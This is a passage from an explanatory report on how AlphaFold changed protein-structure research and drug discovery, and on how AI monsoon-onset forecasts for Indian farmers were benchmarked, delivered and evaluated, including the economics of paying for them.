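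AlphaFold made a prediction for nearly every protein, so there is no untouched comparison group. Mohnen and Gans instead compare proteins by *coverage*, the share of a protein's amino acids that AlphaFold predicts with a confidence of at least 70. They ask whether experiments on high-coverage proteins grew faster after 2021 than experiments on low-coverage ones. They adjust for characteristics such as a protein's length, its links to disease and how much attention it had received before. In their model,

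relative rate of experiments after the release = e^(*β* × coverage).

For follow-up experiments on proteins that already had a structure, *β* is about 0.49, which means that the rate for a fully covered protein rose by 64% relative to a protein with no coverage. However, almost no proteins have zero coverage, and average coverage is 87%. The difference between the top and bottom quarters of proteins is 21%.

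First structures of unsolved proteins did not become more common. The effect of full coverage on the yearly chance that a protein gets its first structure was roughly

0.4 − 0.4 × *D* percentage points,

where *D* is the protein's distance from the nearest protein solved before 2017, measured along a tree of similar sequences. The usual chance is only about 0.2% a year. The effect is positive for close relatives of solved proteins, zero at a distance of about 1, and negative beyond that, where most unsolved proteins are.

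| Type of new experimental structure | Change in rate with full coverage |
|---|---|
| A new shape of an already solved protein | +41% |
| A protein with a biologically relevant molecule attached | +22% |
| The first structure in a family of similar proteins | −49% |
| A fold that nobody had seen before | −62% |

AlphaFold seems to have steered experimenters towards proteins it predicts well, but also towards questions its predictions can't resolve. It usually predicts one static shape, but many proteins change shape as they work or when a drug binds to them. Measuring those other shapes is a sensible use of an expensive laboratory if the basic shape is available for free.

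The apparent loss of new families and folds is more worrying but less certain. Mohnen and Gans ran a placebo test that treated 2016 as the release year, which also showed a fall in first structures, so part of the decline began before AlphaFold. The 41% rise in total experiments with full coverage also depends on the adjustments. In the raw figures, experiments increased most on the proteins that AlphaFold predicts worst. Mohnen and Gans attribute this partly to better electron microscopy, which made large and difficult proteins more accessible in the same years.

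Sun and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about new proteins. They measured the share of each project's structures that came from groups of similar proteins that nobody had solved before. This share fell by 1.2 percentage points a year until AlphaFold 2 came out, then stopped falling. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins whose structures it predicts with high confidence.

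The two teams use different comparisons. Sun and colleagues follow the whole field over time, so other changes around 2021 could affect their result, and a share that has been falling for years has to level off eventually. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another, which removes any change common to all proteins, including any general boost from AlphaFold. They also leave out proteins discovered since 2017. These differences don't fully explain why one team finds more new work on confidently predicted proteins and the other finds less. The evidence that follow-up experiments have increased is stronger than the evidence that the search for new structures has either narrowed or widened.

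Research outside structural biology seems to have broadened. About 8% of the proteins in Hill and Stein's main database had an experimentally solved structure before AlphaFold, so the predictions added information mainly about the rest. Non-structural research on the unsolved proteins then grew by 16 to 25% relative to research on the solved ones, or by 35 to 40% counting only 2024. The growth started from a low base, since solved proteins had previously attracted at least nine times as many papers each. Papers about unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it more plausible that the predictions caused the shift.

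The biochemist Andrea Pauli and her group knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, led them to suspect that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that Bouncer can bind. They then did experiments to confirm this.

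### From structures to patients

Better knowledge of biology may eventually lead to better treatments, but there was little sign of this in the data by 2026. Hill and Stein examined an early step in drug development, in which researchers test whether candidate molecules bind to a protein. For the three years after AlphaFold's release, they found no shift in testing towards proteins whose structures it had newly predicted. The estimate is imprecise and excludes tests that drug companies never publish.

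Hill and Stein doubt that scientists had already solved the structures of the proteins that make good drug targets, because drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins and approved drugs target only about 15% of those. They suspect instead that biologists still know too little about what the rest do in disease. AlphaFold also typically predicts a single state of a protein, as Drug Discovery News points out, and a drug may bind to a different one.

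Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles. However, the researchers who built on AlphaFold saw no increase in such citations, which could mean that AlphaFold was used in work already closer to medicine. Citations in clinical articles also don't show whether patients got better.

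Drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, so a project that began with the July 2021 database would finish between 2031 and 2036. The lack of clinical results therefore isn't evidence that AlphaFold failed. Saquinavir, an HIV drug, reached patients in 1995, six years after scientists published the structure of its target, but regulators had sped up the process because of the AIDS epidemic. In April 2026 Hill and Stein thought it was still too early to expect AlphaFold to have led to new drugs on the market, or even in clinical trials.

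More predictions may not shorten the wait much. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, surveyed more than 600 scientists about AI in general. They said it saved them nearly seven hours a week but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If laboratories and clinical trials are the bottleneck, a better model will mostly add to that backlog.

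### Why a company gave it away

DeepMind could work for years on a problem with no immediate product because Google's parent company funded the work. A win at CASP would be public and credible to other scientists, and the prestige probably helped DeepMind recruit researchers. Giving away the predictions added to that prestige and may not have lost the company much revenue, since a general catalogue of structures is useful to thousands of laboratories but hard to sell.

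DeepMind also relied on data that other scientists had shared. Journals require scientists to deposit their protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, where anyone can use them for free. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 170,000 of these structures, which would have cost about $17 billion to determine at $100,000 each.

Scientists have not benefited equally from free access to AlphaFold. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to incorporate AlphaFold 2 successfully into their research, and that the citation gap between the two groups grew.

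DeepMind placed tighter limits on AlphaFold 3, released in 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including potential drugs, so it is much closer to something a drug company would pay for. DeepMind at first offered it only through a restricted website for non-commercial use. Later that year it released the code to academics, again only for non-commercial use. DeepMind's owner had set up a drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, in 2021 after the success of AlphaFold 2. Isomorphic has a clear interest in these limits, and it keeps its own newer drug design system private.

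These restrictions may not be bad for society. A company that has to pay for clinical trials needs some advantage over its rivals, and a drug that reaches patients is worth more than a free prediction that nobody develops into a treatment. But a private model is harder for outside scientists to check or build on, and companies without access may abandon drugs they could otherwise have developed.

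By August 2026 DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, explains that the system had largely done what it was built for and that outside researchers were already continuing the work. This was a reasonable decision for a company, but it is also what one would expect if DeepMind had set its priorities partly by a contest in which it had little left to win.

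Later models will still need new experimental data, and Mohnen and Gans argue that laboratories have too little reason to produce the most useful kind. A structure from an unexplored family of proteins may help future AI systems a great deal, but the laboratory that solves it gets little of that value. In their model,

missing reward = (1 − *θ*) × *τ*,

where *τ* is the experiment's value to later AI systems and *θ* is the share of it that the laboratory or its funder takes into account. If a structure would be worth $50,000 to later systems and the laboratory counts a tenth of that, its decision ignores $45,000. This is a positive externality, and AlphaFold may have made it more important by making follow-up work on familiar proteins cheaper. Mohnen and Gans suggest grants, prizes or contracts for structures from unexplored families, but they don't estimate *τ*, so it is unclear how large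 the payments should be.

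## Monsoon forecasts designed around farmers' decisions

Researchers at the University of Chicago and their partners built a test of AI weather models around one decision, when an Indian farmer should plant. A farmer can lose the crop by planting at the first rain if a dry spell follows, or lose part of the growing season by waiting too long. CASP's assessors, by contrast, score the accuracy of a protein structure and leave biologists to decide what to do with it. In 2025 the Indian government used two of the weather models the researchers had tested to send forecasts to about 38 million farmers.

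### How weather models are usually compared

WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark from Google researchers and their partners, compares global weather models mainly by their average error in standard variables. A typical score is

root mean square error = √(average of (forecast − observation)²),

taken over the whole globe. The variables include temperature, wind and the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. A model that predicts this height well has the large-scale pattern of high and low pressure right, which is very useful for forecasting the weather in Europe or North America. But an Indian farmer wants to know when steady rain will start.

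Developers train AI models towards much the same goal. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* that the training minimises the average global error of forecasts from six hours to a few days ahead. It does not specifically reward a model for predicting the start of a rainy season weeks ahead. Most of the models also learned about rain from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that has known errors in tropical rainfall.

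An average error also doesn't show which mistakes do the most damage. Suppose two models each predict the correct date for the start of the rains in half of all years. In the other years, the first model's date is ten days too late and the second's is eight days too early. The second has the smaller average error, but farmers who follow it will sometimes plant into dry soil and may lose the crop. Farmers who follow the first lose ten days of the season when it is wrong.

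### Testing models on the arrival of the rains

Masiwal and colleagues adapted a definition of monsoon onset that agricultural researchers already used. Onset is the first day of a five-day wet spell that brings at least as much rain as a typical wet spell in that place. The original definition also requires that no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days, which rules out false starts. Checking this for an onset forecast 15 days ahead would require predicting rain 45 days ahead, which current models can't do well. Masiwal and colleagues instead counted only wet spells after June 2, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala in the far south. This removed about 74% of the false starts, but it also excludes any true onset in May.

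The researchers started forecasts twice a week from early May, as a real forecaster would. Many tests instead start shortly before an event already known to have happened, which hides false alarms. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, the researchers counted a predicted onset date as correct if it was within three days of the date from India's rain gauges. The baseline for each area, about 400 kilometres across, was its average onset date since 1901.

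In forecasts made up to 15 days ahead, nearly all the models were more accurate than the average date in central India's main monsoon region, typically by about two days. Most lost that advantage at 16 to 30 days ahead, when farmers still have time to change their plans.

| Model | Main result | Choice for the 2025 programme |
|---|---|---|
| IFS (physics-based, for comparison) | Beat the average date up to about three weeks ahead | Not one of the AI candidates |
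| GenCast | Beat the average date up to about three weeks ahead | Left out, since it needs about 100 times as much computing |
| NeuralGCM | Useful probabilities up to about 20 days ahead | Used |
| AIFS | Small errors and few seasons missed entirely | Used |
| GraphCast | Worse than the average date beyond 15 days | Left out |
| FuXi | Missed the onset entirely in some seasons | Left out |
| FuXi-S2S | Also missed some seasons entirely | Left out, since its developers hadn't released the model |

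GraphCast is a clear example of why the choice of measure matters. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast beat the leading physics-based system on about 90% of standard measures, for forecasts up to ten days ahead. Even if that result is correct, a farmer can't use it to judge forecasts for the third week.

The monsoon starts only once a year, so the main test period, 2019 to 2024, contains at most six onsets for each area. Masiwal and colleagues also tested the models on 1965 to 1978, years outside the training data, although the starting conditions for those forecasts are less accurate because the period predates weather satellites. They say the sample is still too small for a definitive ranking.

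### Comparing a forecast with what farmers already know

The average date is too easy a standard in one respect. On June 26, a farmer whose fields are still dry knows that the monsoon hasn't arrived, but a fixed average takes no account of this. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, correct for it with

chance of onset next week, given none so far = usual chance of onset in that week ÷ usual chance that onset comes after today.

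In one region around 18°N, the usual chance that the monsoon starts in the week after June 26 is 9%. If it has not started by June 26, that chance rises to 42%, because it starts after that date in only about 21% of years.

This simple calculation uses only old rainfall records and the fact that it hasn't rained yet, but the AI models on their own did not consistently beat it when forecasting more than a week ahead. A ministry that had compared the models only with the average date could have sent farmers forecasts that were less accurate than the farmers' own expectations.

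Aitken and colleagues therefore combined the calculation with rainfall forecasts from NeuralGCM and AIFS, giving each source more weight where it had been more informative. They judged the result partly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for onset, 0 for no onset). For a 70% forecast, the penalty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the rains come and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if they don't.

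One week ahead, the blended forecast's Brier score was about 15% better than the farmer-style calculation's. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead, but it lasted up to four weeks ahead in tests on 2000 to 2024 and three weeks in tests on 1965 to 1978. The results for 2000 to 2024 may be slightly too good, because that period overlaps with the AI models' training years and the researchers had picked models that did well.

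### The 2025 forecasts

India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent the forecasts by text message to farmers in 13 states. Precision Development (2025), a nonprofit that advises farmers by phone, led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers. The messages gave probabilities for the monsoon's local onset and left the decision to the farmer.

To see why probabilities help, suppose that waiting to plant costs a farmer 2,000 rupees in lost growing time, while a failed planting costs 10,000. Waiting is worthwhile if

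chance of a false start × 10,000 > 2,000,

so the farmer should wait if the chance is above 20%. A neighbour with some irrigation might lose only 4,000 rupees and should wait only if it is above 50%. If the chance is 30%, the first farmer should wait and the second should plant. A text message telling everyone to wait would be bad advice for the second. Probabilities are harder to understand than instructions, however, and Aitken and colleagues note that people's understanding depends on the wording.

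The focus groups also changed what the researchers forecast. Farmers generally didn't think of rain in April or May as the monsoon, so the forecasts counted only rain after the monsoon had officially reached Kerala.

In 2025, the monsoon reached the mainland on May 24, eight days early, but by May 29 it had stopped moving north, and it stalled for more than two weeks. Farmers further north who planted because of the early start risked losing their seed. In forecasts started on May 20, both AI models predicted the early rain in the south and the long dry spell in central India. The table shows their results for central India's main monsoon region.

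| | Average date | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 1 to 15 days ahead | 6.0 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| False alarms, 1 to 15 days ahead | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Average error, 16 to 30 days ahead | 6.0 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False alarms, 16 to 30 days ahead | 28.6% | 34.0% | 29.9% |

In 2025, the blended forecast's Brier score was about 20% better than that of past averages. The forecast was about as accurate as in an ordinary year, so its large lead mostly reflects how badly past averages did in 2025. The researchers publicly archived each forecast as they made it, so, like the competitors at CASP, they couldn't revise it later.

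However, some forecasts arrived late. Of the 28 areas that received forecasts, each about 200 kilometres across, the monsoon had already begun in seven before the first message went out. Five more received a forecast one to three days after onset. Aitken and colleagues exclude these late forecasts from their accuracy figures, which is reasonable for judging the model. But the 38 million presumably includes the farmers who received them, so that figure overstates how many people got useful information.

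According to Agri Times (2026), the government says that 31% to 52% of farmers adjusted their planting decisions, including when to sow and which crops to grow. That is encouraging, but farmers change their plans in most years anyway, and people who received a free service may overstate its effect when asked. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* credits the forecasts with helping farmers adapt to the unusual season. Showing that the forecasts helped would require a comparison group. Precision Development did randomise part of the roll-out in the state of Odisha, where some areas received the forecasts by recorded voice call.

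### The 2026 season

The India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, launched its own AI forecast of local monsoon onset in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). The system combines AI with physics-based models and issues probabilities every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. Outlook Business quotes a minister as saying that its margin of error is about four days. That figure is hard to judge without the lead time and a comparison, since using the average onset date as the forecast would have been off by six days in central India in 2025.

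On May 15 the IMD forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala by May 26, according to Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*. It arrived about five days after the forecast's four-day margin of error had passed, as Deccan Chronicle complained in *Monsoon* (2026). The monsoon then stalled, and by mid-June rainfall was 38% below normal nationally and 62% below normal in central India, according to Sangomla (2026) in *India’s monsoon has hit a pause*.

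The missed date for Kerala is weak evidence about the new local forecasts, because onset there has little correlation with onset in the rest of the country. Scoring each Wednesday's local probabilities against the rain gauges would be a better check. Aitken and colleagues also planned to archive their own 2026 forecasts publicly, which would allow a direct comparison. A year like 2026 matters a lot for that comparison because, when the rains depart from the usual pattern, a good forecast helps most and a wrong one can do the most harm.

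### What farmers in Telangana did with a forecast

The best evidence that farmers benefit from onset forecasts comes from a randomised trial in the state of Telangana, which Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*. The trial tested a forecast from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Research in 2022, three years before the AI programme. It therefore measures what an accurate forecast can be worth, not what the later text messages achieved.

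The researchers randomly assigned 100 villages to be offered the forecast, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to receive neither. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, the forecast was for a likely onset between June 11 and 19, a dry spell until June 29, and then continuous rain. It came about 40 days ahead and proved right.

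Before hearing the forecast, each farmer distributed ten beans across two-week periods to show when they expected the monsoon to come. Farmers who then received the forecast had expectations 26% closer to the actual date than the comparison group's. The forecast was good news for farmers who had expected a late monsoon and bad news for those who had expected an early one, so the researchers analyzed these groups separately. The table compares farmers offered the forecast with farmers in the comparison group who had similar initial expectations.

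| | Forecast was later than expected | Forecast was as expected | Forecast was earlier than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | −3% | +21% |
| Spending on seed, labour and other inputs | −9% | −4% | +31% |
| Harvest by weight | −25% | −16% | +22% |
| Farm profit | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 |

Only the 22% cut in land, the 31% rise in spending and the 25% smaller harvest are statistically significant at the 5% level. Farmers who got good news were also 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop such as cotton. Those who got bad news seem to have turned to other businesses, but these estimates are imprecise.

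Farmers acted on the forecast, but their profits did not rise in any group. Burlig and colleagues attribute this to heavy floods in July, which were unrelated to when the monsoon began. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, those who got good news earned $498 more, but that estimate is also far from statistically significant, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

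The welfare results look better. Across all farmers offered the forecast, food consumption rose by 7%, and an index of consumption, assets and savings rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Both results are only just significant, and the food result loses significance after a correction for testing several outcomes. It is also unclear how farmers paid for the extra food. The index rose most among farmers who got bad news, whose farm profits fell by $401. They may have saved money by planting less or earned more elsewhere, but chance could also explain part of the pattern.

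Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's profits are the wrong measure. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood and no flood comes, farmers who took precautions will look worse off, although the precautions were sensible. A cautious farmer may also accept a lower average income in exchange for protection against a disastrous year. The researchers propose measuring whether farmers change their decisions, reasoning that they do so only when the information is worth something to them.

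That is a good reason to run trials over several years, but a weaker reason to accept changed decisions as proof of a benefit. Accepting them as proof assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that farmers understand them. A farmer might also change plans and leave a field empty after misreading a message.

The AI programme could have had a smaller effect than the Telangana trial. In the trial, staff visited farmers in person, working with a research organisation that farmers in the region knew and trusted, and more than 85% accepted the forecast. The AI programme's text messages were easier to ignore, and in 2025 they arrived only two to four weeks before the rains, which left less time to rent land or change crops. But the trial took place in an average monsoon year, and a warning might be worth more in a year like 2025.

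### Why private sellers supply too few forecasts

Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the paper titled *The value of forecasts*, call forecast information a public good that private markets undersupply. One farmer can use a forecast without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop people from passing it on. Suppose a forecast costs $2 million a year to produce and is worth $1 to each of 10 million farmers. Its social value is $8 million after costs. If only one farmer in ten pays $1 and the rest hear the forecast from neighbours, the seller takes in $1 million. The private value is then a loss of $1 million, so no company would offer the forecast.

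Farmers in the trial were not willing to pay much for the forecast. Burlig and colleagues suggest that some bid low because they expected to hear the forecast from others. This may be true, but the researchers found no sign that the forecast changed the expectations of neighbours who hadn't received it. Farmers may also have had little cash in May or little reason to trust a new product, in which case low bids would be a poor guide to the forecast's value.

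The 2025 programme relied on organisations that didn't need farmers to pay. Google and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European governments fund, had released their models for free, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2. The IMD had published more than a century of rainfall records. The Gates Foundation, the Wellspring Philanthropic Fund and the AIM for Scale initiative helped fund the Chicago group's work. The ministry sent the messages through its m-Kisan platform.

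Governments and donors have several ways to create demand for something its users can't pay for:

- **Procurement.** A ministry can buy one forecast for everyone. It could require bidders to beat the farmer-style calculation on local rain gauges two to four weeks ahead. If it paid by the number of messages sent, a supplier would have no reason to care whether they arrived before the rains.
- **Prizes.** A funder pays only for success and doesn't have to guess which method will work. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages water in the American West, offered $800,000 in a contest for forecasts of temperature and rain three to six weeks ahead. A prize works only as well as its scoring rule, and the winner still needs someone to deliver the forecasts.
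- **Advance market commitments.** Donors promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets set standards. In 2007 they pledged $1.5 billion in this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The economist Michael Kremer, who helped develop the idea, is also one of the researchers behind the monsoon forecasts.
- **Grants.** Foundations can pay for work that nobody would sell, such as building the benchmark or testing messages with farmers. But a grant can run out before a government takes over, so the IMD's move to its own system is a good sign if its forecasts are at least as accurate.

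### Costs and benefits

Burlig and colleagues say that forecasts improve welfare about as much as other farm programmes do, at far lower cost. They compare the gain of 0.06 standard deviations they found from forecasts with gains of 0.02 from emergency loans and 0.11 from irrigation in other studies. The cost advantage is very plausible, since an extra text message costs almost nothing and an irrigation canal is expensive. The comparison of benefits is less precise, because the studies built their welfare indices from different components.

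Whether a national programme would break even depends heavily on the size of the benefit, which is uncertain. Food consumption in the trial rose by $0.87 per person a month, or about $4.35 for a household of five. If the programme cost 10 cents per household and each household that benefited gained this amount for only one month, about 2.3% of households would have to benefit for it to break even (0.10 ÷ 4.35). But the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about $0.05 to $1.69 per person, and at the lower end about 43% of households would have to benefit.

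The 10 cents is an assumption, and it would have to cover running the models, testing the messages and correcting mistakes as well as sending texts. The calculation also leaves out farmers who lose a crop because they trusted a wrong forecast. In Telangana, the Potsdam forecast would have been right in 73% of years between 1965 and 2015, and the trial took place in a year when it was accurate. The average benefit over many years is therefore probably lower, though extreme seasons could raise it.

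A forecast sent to millions of farmers can also change prices, which a trial in 100 villages would hardly show. If many farmers plant more cotton after a favorable forecast, the price may fall, which hurts cotton growers who never got the forecast and helps the people who buy from them. Aitken and colleagues assume in their model that one farmer's decisions don't affect another's income, which is reasonable for a single village but much less so for 38 million farmers.
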